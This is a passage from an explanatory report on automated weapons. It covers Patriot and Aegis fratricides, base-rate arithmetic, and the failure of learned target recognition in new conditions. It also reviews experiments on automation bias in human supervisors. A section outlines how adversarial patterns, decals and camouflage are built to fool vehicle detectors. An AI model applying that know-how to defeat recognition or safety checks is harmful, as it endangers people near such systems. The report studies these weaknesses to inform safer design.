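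US Central Command, which ran the war, published a different account. As The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises it, a Patriot battery mistook the jet itself for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later another battery, closer to the front, also classified the jet as a missile and concluded that the missile was aimed at the battery. Each report made the operators more confident in the others. The command centre then ordered two missiles launched.

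In Hawley's account, a safeguard failed because the person using it did not know, or forgot, what mode the weapons were in. In Central Command's, people gave a deliberate order based on three reports that all contained the same error. Hawley worked on the Army's follow-up study, but he wrote his account more than a decade later. In both accounts, nobody in the chain questioned the classification in time.

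An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he could have aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley considers the recommendation unfair, and Central Command said in 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted. The crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. The board criticised that training for emphasising "rote drills". According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly for ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of other aircraft had atrophied.

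The general in charge of air defence training asked how a crew could be vigilant at the right moment after "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley answers that people are very poor at this kind of monitoring, and that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated. He had warned the Army about this problem in an unpublished paper in 1992. Hawley is describing his own correct prediction, which calls for some caution, but a later test supports him. When the Army tried out new Patriot software in 2006, written partly to prevent such accidents, simulated fratricides were still "all-too-frequent", according to Hawley.

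### Two engagements out of eleven

US Patriot units made 11 engagements during the invasion. In nine they shot down Iraqi ballistic missiles, and in the other two they shot down the Tornado and the F/A-18, so 18% of the engagements were fratricides. *Patriot = H.A.L.?* (2004), which describes an investigation by the television programme 60 Minutes, reports three friendly targets in 12 uses. The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, also counted three fratricide incidents involving Patriot, but in one of them an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery, which may explain the difference.

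The 18% figure is the share of shots that were wrong. It does not show how often Patriot misidentified friendly aircraft as missiles, because it leaves out the friendly aircraft that flew past safely. Suppose, for example, that 40 hostile missiles approach a defended area during a campaign and friendly aircraft pass through it 4,000 times. The software flags 95% of the missiles and wrongly flags 1% of the friendly passes.

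| | Flagged as hostile | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 40 hostile missiles | 38 | 2 |
| 4,000 friendly passes | 40 | 3,960 |

Of the 78 alarms, 40 are false. A crew that fired at every alarm would shoot at more friends than enemies, even though the software correctly identifies 99% of friendly aircraft. To bring false alarms down to 5% of all alarms, engineers would have to cut the error rate on friendly passes from 1% to 0.05%.

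Iraq in 2003 was a much harder case. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or individual flights. The Defense Science Board put the ratio at roughly 4,000 sorties for every missile engaged, compared with 100 to 1 in the example. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that Patriot crews did not fire at six more Iraqi missiles because of where they were going to land. Counting those six, the ratio was about 2,700 to 1. At a 1% error rate, 41,000 sorties would have produced about 410 false alarms.

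Patriot units wrongly shot down two friendly aircraft, or one per 20,500 sorties. If each sortie was one chance for a mistake, the software, crews and procedures together avoided this mistake more than 99.99% of the time. But friendly aircraft still made up nearly a fifth of the targets Patriot units fired at.

False alarms probably far outnumbered mistaken shots. Robert Riggs, a television reporter who travelled with a Patriot battery, told 60 Minutes that the screens showed incoming missiles that did not exist and labelled American aircraft as missiles. This is one witness's account of one battery, but it is consistent with that estimate.

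One in 20,500 is also an unreliable error rate. Many sorties never came near a Patriot battery, while others passed several, and the Defense Science Board estimated that there were millions of possible sightings of friendly aircraft. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its permission, so later flights did not test the crews in the same way. The error rate for aircraft with a dead transponder that descend towards a battery would be more useful. It was probably far higher, but no published figure exists.

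### Iran Air flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that airliners shared with military jets. About seven minutes later the Vincennes fired two missiles at the Airbus, killing all 290 people on board.

The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the data recorded by Aegis were accurate. The aircraft was climbing, and its transponder was sending a civilian code. But sailors in the ship's combat information centre told the captain that it was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them and speeding up. One operator had probably left his IFF equipment set on the airport and picked up the code of a military aircraft there. Fogarty's team attributed much of the remaining error to stress and expectation. The crew was in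 a gun battle, had heard warnings about F-14s and interpreted the readings to fit the attack they expected.

The ship's large displays did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so someone had to compare successive altitude readings on a smaller screen. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, followed the same aircraft and judged that it was not a threat.

The Vincennes accident is a stronger argument for displays that a frightened person can read correctly than for leaving the decision to fire to a computer. Accurate data about an aircraft's height and speed do not establish what it is or what its pilot intends. An automatic rule to fire at any unidentified aircraft that left Bandar Abbas, flew towards the ship and ignored radio warnings might have killed the same 290 people.

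Researchers on human error widely discussed the Vincennes incident, but Hawley found no mention of it when he reviewed about 20 years of the Army's assessments of how soldiers worked with Patriot.

### The Red Sea, December 2024

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, two American F/A-18 Super Hornets were returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg, which was responsible for the carrier group's air defence, fired a missile at each of them. The first jet's crew watched the missile turn towards them and ejected before it hit. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind its target. The Gettysburg's crew had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

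The carrier group had attacked the Houthis in Yemen that evening, and the Houthis had responded with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the Navy expected. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), based on the Navy's investigation, reports that sailors on the Gettysburg believed all friendly aircraft had landed. They labelled the two jets "unknown" and then mistook the first for an anti-ship cruise missile.

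Several systems that could have corrected them were faulty. Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had gone down for about three hours that evening. The ship's IFF equipment had failed intermittently for weeks, but the sailors on duty did not know this. According to The Washington Times (2025), they had taken over at a shift change while the jets were returning. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship had also reduced its radar coverage to let a helicopter land, and that the group's radar plane was having radar trouble.

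Then someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." For almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement, the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire. The two launches were about a minute apart, so even a prompt order might have come too late for the second jet. But the long delay shows that a working cease-fire command is not enough to stop a mistake.

Investigators concluded that the captain's decision to fire was "neither responsible nor prudent", but also that action at several levels could have prevented it. The Navy removed him from command in January 2025. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the accident to too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and poor cohesion across the group, but does not mention the faulty equipment. At a press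 conference, however, a Navy officer said that the IFF software problem affected ships across the fleet, and another said that the Navy had since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies.

### Checks that fail together

In principle, a second check should remove most false alarms. In the example with 40 false alarms, suppose the crew queries every flagged aircraft and 90% of the friendly ones reply. Only four false alarms remain, and their share of all alarms falls from about half to about a tenth. This calculation holds only if friendly aircraft misidentified by the first check are no more likely than other friendly aircraft to fail the second.

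The checks in these accidents were not independent in this way. Patriot's software counted the lack of an IFF reply as a sign that an object was a missile. The crew therefore learned nothing new when the Tornado did not answer their query, because its dead transponder had already helped to produce the alarm. In Central Command's account of the F/A-18, two batteries and a headquarters agreed, which looked like strong confirmation, but all three were making the same mistake about the same radar track. On the Vincennes, the reading that seemed to confirm an F-14 came from a different aircraft.

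The Defense Science Board found that encrypted IFF had performed "very poorly" in Iraq, as it had in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. The board also recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft. A corridor is a good second check because it depends on an aircraft's position rather than a working transponder. The Tornado had followed the published return procedures, but the planners who wrote them had not accounted for the positions of the Patriot batteries.

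### Army and Navy practice

Paul Scharre's 2018 book *Army of None* compares how the Army ran Patriot with how the Navy ran Aegis. Before a deployment, an Aegis captain and crew decide which threats the system may engage automatically, where and under what conditions, and they test these settings repeatedly. They can also block all firing with a switch. Patriot crews, by contrast, learned to trust a mode that someone else had designed. Scharre concludes that a well-run organisation can use a dangerous automated weapon safely, but only with constant effort.

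Hawley describes Patriot's automatic mode as mostly all or nothing, with few points at which an operator could influence an engagement, so even an excellent crew would have had fewer chances to intervene than an Aegis crew. Patriot also had fewer staff, with two people in a van running a battery's engagements, whereas an Aegis cruiser has a room of specialists. After 2003 the Army tested a new coordination centre for Patriot battalions that resembled an Aegis cruiser's combat information centre. It also added a control called Weapon Safe. According to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011), this makes the system wait for an operator's explicit consent before it engages a target.

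Weapon Safe was a fairly simple change, but the Army found it harder to keep experienced people in the crews. Hawley writes that the Army's routine personnel practices moved operators on before they became proficient. He also writes that Patriot units still fell short of the aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres that Perrow's critics had studied, where people stay wary even when everything seems to be working. That wariness is hard to maintain in a unit whose members keep changing.

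The Gettysburg accident complicates the favourable view of the Navy. The ship had a mature Aegis system and decades of Navy experience behind it, but it had operated with the carrier group on only seven of the 45 days before the accident. Good organisation can evidently deteriorate within a few months, and a crew may not notice until something goes wrong.

The Navy's record in the Red Sea still looks better than Patriot's in 2003. The Houthis had tried to attack its ships more than 200 times, more than 30 American warships took part in the fighting, and the Gettysburg's is the only publicly known case of a ship shooting down a friendly aircraft. But the 200 figure counts attempted Houthi attacks rather than the Navy's own shots, so it cannot be compared directly with Patriot's two in 11. The ships also faced many slow drones, which give a crew more time to think than ballistic missiles do.

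### Why none of these accidents widened a war

Three of the four aircraft belonged to the United States or Britain, and neither country had any reason to retaliate against its own side. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that Central Command found no negligence by the Patriot crew, and the Ministry of Defence thanked the US Army for its help with the British inquiry. Allies can share flight recorders and witness statements, which enemies rarely do.

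Iran Air 655 is the only one of the four accidents in which the victims' government was hostile, and Iran did not attack American forces in response. Iran had been at war with Iraq for nearly eight years and had lost several ships and boats to the US Navy that April. It took its case to the International Court of Justice, and in 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families.

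Many Iranians refused to believe that a modern cruiser could mistake an airliner for a fighter, and concluded that the attack was deliberate. Two weeks after the shootdown, Iran accepted a ceasefire with Iraq, and some historians think the attack helped persuade its leaders that the United States was about to join the war against them. If so, they mistook an accident for a deliberate signal, which is one of the misunderstandings that escalation theorists fear. Iran's exhausted government backed down, but a stronger or more confident one might not have.

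None of the four aircraft had an automated system ready to fire back, so a flash war could not have started from these accidents.

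## Tests of how target recognition fails in new conditions

Unlike Patriot's software, most newer systems that search images for vehicles, drones or people learn what to look for from examples. Engineers have to test such a system on images that differ from its training data to find out where it fails.

### From pixels to a confidence score

A digital image is a grid of numbers that record the brightness of each pixel. A neural network multiplies and adds these numbers in many layers. The early layers typically respond to edges and textures, and the later ones to combinations of them, such as wheels or a gun barrel. The last layer produces a score for each class on a fixed list, such as tank, truck and bus. During training, software compares these scores with labels that people gave the images. It then adjusts the network's internal numbers, often millions of them, so that the correct class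 scores higher next time.

A standard formula called softmax turns the scores into confidence values that add up to 100%:

confidence in class k = e^(score of k) / sum of e^(score) over all classes

Suppose a picture of a tank scores 5 for tank, 2 for truck and 1 for bus. The confidence in "tank" is 148 / (148 + 7.4 + 2.7), or 94%. A picture of a combine harvester, which is not on the list, scores 1, −2 and −3. Every score is four lower, so the picture matches every class less well. But softmax depends only on the differences between scores, which are the same, so the network labels the harvester a tank with 94% confidence.

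Engineers can calibrate a network so that labels with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time, but the calibration holds only for images like those used to calibrate it. Detectors, which search a whole scene and mark the objects in it, have extra protection because they also learn what to ignore, and they report only objects that score above a threshold. But they learn what to ignore from training images, so an unfamiliar object can still score above the threshold.

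A target recognition system may fail because the weather, terrain or sensor has changed, because it meets an object that was not in its training data, or because an enemy is trying to fool it. In *AI and International Security*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, Puscas classes brittleness as an unintended safety failure and deliberate attacks as a security risk. More varied training data can help with weather, but an enemy will look for whatever the new data still leave out.

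### Changed conditions

In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program had been trained on one sensor's angled views of a single surface-to-surface missile. The Air Force then gave it data from a different sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. The program was right about 25% of the time but was 90% confident. Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm, and did not think the Air Force should give up on AI for finding targets.

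The 25% accuracy figure came from a test of an experimental program, although Air Force Times has since described it as accuracy "in real conditions". The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the result does not show which change caused the failure.

The more recent *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) changed one condition at a time. It used synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds images from radar echoes and works at night and through cloud. The network had to tell apart 40 models of civilian vehicle, so guessing would be right 2.5% of the time. After training on vehicles on sandstone and bare soil, it identified 96.8% correctly in new images of the same scenes, but only 22.8% in factory, urban and woodland scenes.

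One reason for the drop in accuracy was that the network had partly learned to recognize the ground instead of the vehicles. In a separate test on familiar scenes, Shaya blacked out the vehicle in every image and trained a network on what was left. It still identified 63.3% of the vehicles correctly. In unfamiliar scenes the ground was misleading, and hiding most of it raised accuracy from 22.8% to 30.8%. That is still very low, so the background explains only part of the drop.

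Shaya also varied the angle at which the radar pointed down. Networks trained at a single angle were 83–89% accurate at that angle. Average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% when it was 30 degrees away, and 26% when it was 45 degrees away. Training at more angles did not help, but Shaya kept the total number of images fixed, so each extra angle left fewer images for the others. An army that could collect many images at every angle might do better.

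The older benchmark in this field, MSTAR, did not reveal the problem because its standard test barely changes the conditions. Networks train on radar images of ten military vehicles taken at a downward angle of 17 degrees, then score about 99% on images taken at 15 degrees.

Shaya's results come from a single-author preprint and do not translate directly into a weapon's error rate. Mistaking one model of car for another counted as a failure, but a weapon that only has to tell cars from tanks has an easier task. The test was also too easy in one way, because every image contained a vehicle. A weapon has to find the vehicle first, and may mistake something else, such as a shed, for one.

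*Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) sets out a test of drone detection at ten levels of fog. The test compares accuracy at each level with accuracy in clear air and checks whether fog also produces false detections. Armies can prepare for some of these conditions by training detectors on bad-weather images. *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026) cites an earlier comparison in which this generally worked better than cleaning up the images first.

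### Unfamiliar objects

An army will never have pictures of every vehicle from every angle, especially of its enemies' newest vehicles. To simulate this, Shaya trained the network on images of 30 vehicle models from two angles and of the other ten from only one. Shaya then tested whether the network could identify those ten from the other angle.

When the angles were 45 degrees apart, the system identified only 9% of these images correctly, compared with 22.4% when no vehicle had training images from the second angle. It labeled 89.5% of them as one of the 30 vehicle models it had seen from that angle, apparently because it had learned that any image from there must show one of those vehicles. It identified 68.6% of the images of those 30 models correctly, so an operator who tested it only on them would have thought it fairly competent.

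Shaya calls such errors confident misidentifications, although the published tables record which label the network chose and not how confident it was. The proposed remedy is to send an image to an analyst whenever the nearest training images of a possible match are from a very different angle, which the system can check because it knows the angle of each image. This works for a gap in the library that the owner knows about, but not for a vehicle that nobody thought to include.

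Engineers can fill some of the gaps with artificial images, which they make by building a 3D model of a vehicle and calculating the radar image it would produce. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026) warns that a well-known public set of such images makes the method look better than it is, because its makers had detailed information about the exact vehicles they modeled. A tank in the field may have different equipment, such as added side skirts.

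### Deliberate deception

Decoys are the oldest way to deceive a target recogniser, and an enemy can use them without knowing anything about the software. If an inflatable launcher looks the same as a real one in the sensor data, even a perfectly trained network will label it a launcher.

An adversarial pattern is more specialised. The attacker runs a network on many images and calculates how each small change to a pattern would affect the network's scores. By repeating this thousands of times, the attacker finds a pattern that lowers the score for "vehicle". ARI, an American AI policy group, cites an experiment that exploited the same vulnerability by using a few pieces of tape to make software read a stop sign as a speed limit sign.

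Much of the evidence comes from patterns that researchers pasted into digital images. A real pattern has to work after it has been printed, in sunlight, and when photographed from several hundred feet up. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, designed decals for vehicle roofs using only colours their printer could reproduce. They compared each decal with another of the same size, since covering part of a roof with anything can confuse a detector. On the four object detectors they tested, the designed pattern raised the attack's success rate by at most 2.6 percentage points over the comparison decal, even in simulation. It worked better on some networks that label an image pixel by pixel.

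When the researchers printed the decals and photographed them, they could not detect any effect. The trial was small, and its results were consistent with a success rate as high as 13.3%, so it could not rule out the 12.1% that their simulations had predicted. They cite two earlier studies that also found such attacks much weaker on physical objects than on a computer, and one that got patterns to work on real cars.

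*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports more success with camouflage for the whole vehicle. The experimenters projected their patterns onto plastic models 18 centimetres long in near-darkness, and detection scores fell below the threshold. But they had only a few images, and the test conditions were very different from those of a full-sized vehicle on a road.

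Making the decals required full access to two of the networks they were designed against, which an enemy will rarely have for a secret weapon. But it may capture a drone that failed to explode and study the software. Decoys and nets are likely to remain the more common threat because they are cheap and can fool people too.

### Newer models and human analysts

Some of the failures above may soon be out of date, since there is some evidence that newer models generalise better. On MSTAR, a small network that Shaya trained from scratch scored 80.6%, while a modern network first trained on ordinary photographs scored 99.1%.

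But that was in familiar conditions. Since 2021 researchers have built large radar models, including SARATR-X, which learned from about 180,000 radar images before being trained to identify vehicles. In Shaya's unfamiliar scenes it scored 16.8%, lower than the network that had started with photographs. The order was reversed in another benchmark, so the ranking means little, but both networks scored badly on both tests. Progress in commercial image recognition may carry over slowly to target recognition, because radar and infrared images of foreign weapons are much scarcer than photographs of everyday objects.

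New data can fix a specific weakness. Project Maven, the Pentagon's main program for finding objects in drone and satellite images, was trained largely on images of Afghanistan. ARI reports that Maven was of little use for following refugees in Ukraine after Russia's 2022 invasion, and that new satellite images of Ukraine were then added to its training data. Such retraining could help in a long war, but a weapon sent into a sudden crisis may have to rely on its existing training data.

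People also make mistakes, and a recogniser only has to do better than the people who would otherwise do the job. According to Pentagon data published by Bloomberg in 2024 and reported by Air Force Times, human analysts identified objects correctly 84% of the time and Maven about 60%. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven fell below 30%. Comparing that last figure with the analysts' 84% would be unfair, because people also see worse in fog. A fair test would give both the same images and the same time. Maven would compare much better if each had to get through 10,000 images in an hour, and analysts might do better still if they could ask for a second photograph.

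The consequences of errors also matter, but a single accuracy figure doesn't measure them. Whether an analyst overlooks a launcher or labels a school bus a launcher, it counts as one mistake.

### Trials of whole systems

A weapon can also fail when its target recognition works correctly. In 2025 the US Navy had three failures with unarmed drone boats off California and elsewhere, and no published account attributes any of them to target recognition.

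In May, the Navy was trying to launch 30 boats when many of them rejected their inputs and stopped. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* reports that more than a dozen stopped, all running Anduril's Lattice software. A Wall Street Journal report, excerpted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, describes crews towing boats to shore until nine the next morning. Stopping is a sensible response when one boat has a problem, but a dozen drifting boats endanger everyone around them. Four sailors wrote afterwards that the software posed an "extreme risk to force" unless it was corrected immediately. Chomsky, in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, relays the company's reply that the cause was a software fault, which it fixed before testing resumed.

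On 23 June a drone boat under tow accelerated and capsized the towboat, throwing its captain into the water. In DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, a Navy spokesperson said the drone had received an "inadvertent command", but would not say whether a person or a malfunction was responsible. Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, excerpted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026), reports the investigators' finding that an operator on the dock had accidentally released the lock that kept the drone out of autonomous mode.

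In that mode, the drone was supposed to stay 80 metres from every other object, which it could not do while tied to another boat. The captain had no way to take control. A person's wrong command started the incident, but the design made it dangerous for three minutes. The Navy's program afterwards added a physical button to block accidental commands and made the boats display their mode more clearly.

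In July one drone boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix its software, another hit it and ran over its deck. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) notes that boats with human crews collide regularly and attract less attention. A source told Reuters, in a report carried by Dawn, that the June and July accidents both involved software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and outside suppliers' autonomy software. The public accounts do not explain why the moving boat failed to avoid the stalled one.

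A failure rate is harder to establish than a count of failures because it also requires the number of comparable tests. After two of Anduril's Altius drones crashed in Air Force tests in 2025, the company called the crashes isolated examples among hundreds of tests and said that Altius had flown for more than 2,000 hours. Reuters could not find out how many of those flights had failed. Two crashes would be a failure rate of 1% in 200 similar flights, but 10% in 20. Companies also test to find faults, so a company that honestly tests the limits of its drones may record more crashes than a cautious one.

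### How many trials are enough

Suppose a weapon attacks the wrong object with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that p is below 1 in 10,000, testers need enough failure-free trials to bring this chance down to 5% when p is exactly 1 in 10,000:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0001) ≈ 29,956

That is about 30,000 trials without a failure, or more than eight years of testing at ten trials a day. If one failure occurs, the requirement rises to about 47,000 trials. A software update that changes how the weapon recognises targets can make the earlier trials much less relevant.

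Even a perfect record covers only the conditions that the testers sampled. If all 30,000 trials took place in summer, but 2% of real missions take place in snow and the weapon fails in 10% of those, its overall failure rate is at least 0.2%, or 1 in 500. That is 20 times the limit that the tests seemed to establish. Repeating trials on the same targets does not solve this problem, because 30,000 passes over the same six trucks show little about how well the weapon recognizes other vehicles.

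Simulation makes 30,000 trials affordable, but it contains only the difficulties its programmers thought of. In *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us*, Cummings (2026) argues from the experience of driverless cars that many hidden faults appear only in real-world tests. Cummings, a former US Navy pilot who now studies autonomous systems, wants governments to build physical test ranges for AI and prefers strict testing rules to a ban on AI weapons.

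Tests are most useful for finding particular faults, since one bad result proves that a fault exists, and for comparing two versions of a weapon under the same conditions. They can't provide an error rate for combat, because nobody knows beforehand how often a weapon will encounter smoke, jamming or decoys, and an enemy will try to create the conditions in which the weapon performs worst. Combat provides some of the missing evidence, though armies seldom publish how many attacks were attempted.

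### A thousand drones with the same fault

If each of 1,000 drones has an independent 1% chance of a disabling fault, about 10 will fail. More than 20 failures would be very unlikely, so a commander can plan for the expected losses by sending a few spares.

Now suppose all the drones run the same software, and there is a 1% chance that it contains a fault the day's conditions will trigger. The average number of failures is still 10, but 99 times in 100 no drone fails, and once in 100 all 1,000 do. Spares with the same software would fail too. If the fault makes the drones misidentify targets rather than stop working, the consequences could be far worse than a failed mission, because the drones might attack many wrong objects before anyone realised the mistakes had a common cause.

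An army could split the fleet between two independently developed programs. If each independently has a 1% chance of failing, the chance of losing all 1,000 drones falls from 1% to 0.01%, but the chance of losing at least half rises to about 2%. Two programs trained on the same images would probably share many blind spots, so the benefit would be smaller. Common software also lets engineers who find a fault correct it in every drone at once.

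### Narrow limits on place and target

An army can avoid many of these problems by using the weapon where few other things could be mistaken for its target. In the earlier example of 10,000 vehicles on a road, 100 of them missile launchers, a recogniser flagged 95% of the launchers and 5% of the other vehicles, so about five in every six alarms were false.

Suppose the army now confines the weapon to a closed military zone that holds 50 of the launchers and 200 other vehicles. With the same error rates, the weapon flags about 48 launchers and 10 other vehicles, so about one alarm in six is false. The number of wrongly flagged vehicles drops from 495 to 10 without any improvement in the software.

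Limits on the type of target work in a similar way. A large warship at sea is easier to tell from its surroundings than a pickup truck that may carry soldiers, and a weapon that attacks only radar transmitters can ignore almost everything else. Limits make the weapon safer but also cause it to miss targets, since half the launchers in the example are outside the zone. The limit on place also depends on accurate navigation, and an enemy that jams or falsifies satellite signals could lead the weapon over the boundary.

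## Experiments on human supervisors

A human on the loop makes a weapon safer only by noticing its mistakes and stopping the attack in time. Accident reports mostly describe cases where people failed to do this. Experiments can also measure how often people succeed, because the experimenter decides when the machine's advice is wrong and records how each person responds.

### Trust and attention

Automation bias can lead someone to follow a machine's wrong advice (an error of commission) or to do nothing because the machine gave no alert (an error of omission). The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is good. This can be just as deadly, for example if a ship's crew dismisses a correct missile warning.

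Supervisors may also stop paying attention. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour. Supervising a reliable weapon is a similar task, since hours can pass with nothing to correct.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes the same thing happening to drivers. Tesla's Autopilot steers the car while the driver is supposed to watch the road. Tesla's president tried it in 2016 and wrote that he had driven past exits because he was busy with emails and calls. American regulators later found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a part, even though the drivers' own lives depended on staying alert.

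### Approving an attack or vetoing it

A weapon can wait until a person approves an attack, or it can attack unless a person vetoes it. If the person does nothing, only the second kind attacks.

Suppose a supervisor reviews 60% of proposed attacks in time and catches 80% of the mistakes among those. If the weapon needs approval for each attack, a mistaken attack goes ahead only when the supervisor reviews it and misses the mistake, which happens 12% of the time (0.6 × 0.2). If the weapon attacks unless the same supervisor vetoes it, the mistaken attacks that nobody reviewed also go ahead, and the figure rises to 52% (1 − 0.6 × 0.8).

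But if the weapon needs approval, at least 40% of justified attacks don't happen either. An army can accept that when the target is a supply depot that will still be there tomorrow, but a ship's crew can't when it is an incoming missile. The advantage of approval also disappears if a rushed supervisor starts approving attacks without looking at them.

### Identifying aircraft with advice

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023, final version 2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's, using features such as wing and tail shape. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had 10 or 7 seconds to decide.

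In most rounds, participants gave an answer and then received a recommendation, which they could follow or ignore. The experimenters randomly varied whether the recommendation came from a human analyst or an AI algorithm, whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether the recommendation was right. In the remaining rounds, participants received no advice and could not change their answer.

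Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the rate was about 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think this is because people who know a little about a technology tend to overestimate it, while those who know more are also aware of its limits.

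The 16% figure is less certain than the others because only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants had enough background to answer both questions about AI correctly. The rates also include people who switched from a wrong answer to a right one, which is the intended effect of a decision aid.

Most participants were also bad at the task. During practice they correctly identified an average of 2.65 aircraft out of five, while coin tosses would have averaged 2.5. Someone who is guessing has good reason to follow an adviser that has been extensively tested. The experiment is therefore better evidence of who relies on AI than of who relies on it too much.

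### West Point cadets

Cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, most of whom will become Army officers, later did the same task. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares 236 cadets tested in 2025 with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university. It measures automation bias using only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice.

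When the AI was wrong, members of the public switched to its answer 18.2% of the time and cadets did so 8.3% of the time. These figures are adjusted for differences such as age, sex and accuracy in practice. With the margin of error, the cadets' rate ranges from 4.4% to 12.1%.

These percentages leave out people who had already made the same mistake as the AI, who had nothing to change and would not catch its error either. If first answers in the timed rounds were as accurate as in practice, adding the two groups gives an estimate of the share of AI errors that nobody corrected.

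| When the AI was wrong | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Participant had already made the same mistake (estimated from practice) | 48% | 23% |
| Participant switched to the wrong answer | 18% | 8% |
| AI's error went uncorrected | 66% | 31% |

By this rough estimate, even the cadets failed to correct nearly a third of the AI's errors. Time pressure probably made first answers worse than they were in practice, so the real share may have been higher. The estimate corresponds to the chance that nobody corrects a recognition error, which is the second factor in the chain from such an error to a wider conflict. But it comes from one simple task, so an army could not use it as a real crew's failure rate.

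Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of all trials with an AI adviser. That figure appears to include everyone who kept an answer that already agreed with the AI, so it is a poor measure of distrust.

Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the experimenters described the adviser as well tested, while the description barely affected how often members of the public changed theirs. The researchers take this as a sign that the cadets' trust was better calibrated. But the experimenters randomised the advice, so the "well tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other.

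Training may explain why the cadets did better, but the groups differed in other ways too. The cadets were all in the United States, while the public sample came from nine countries. The cadets volunteered for a small amount of course credit and took the test three years after the public did, following the release of ChatGPT. The researchers argue that the three-year gap doesn't matter, because the aircraft task had not changed and they would expect the public to respond much as it did in 2022. But they did not retest the public, and they accept that wider exposure to AI tools since 2022 explains some of the cadets' greater familiarity with AI.

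### Soldiers who distrust or ignore the software

*Black Box Warfare* (2026) describes two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel took part, using a replica of a real decision-support system for choosing targets. Participants showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, explains that participants approved strikes more readily when the intelligence came from human officers than from the software. More detailed information removed the difference. He found no evidence of automation bias, but calls this a single study with clear limitations.

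This seriously challenges the idea that soldiers automatically defer to AI. But approving AI recommendations less often than human ones does not show that people catch the AI's mistakes. If they approved 80% of wrong recommendations from officers and 70% of those from software, they would be averse to the algorithm and still approve most of its errors. More detail is also useful only if it helps them tell good recommendations from bad ones. An explanation that makes every strike look better supported would raise approval of the mistaken ones too.

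Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested wrong labels directly in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*. They showed 81 Australian trainee officers video clips of about 20 seconds and asked them to use a remotely operated gun to protect soldiers on a reconnaissance mission. In each clip, a stranger approached with a weapon or something harmless, such as a camera. Some clips had correct labels like those image-recognition software produces, some had incorrect labels and some had none. The trainees were allowed to fire only if they had positively identified hostile intent.

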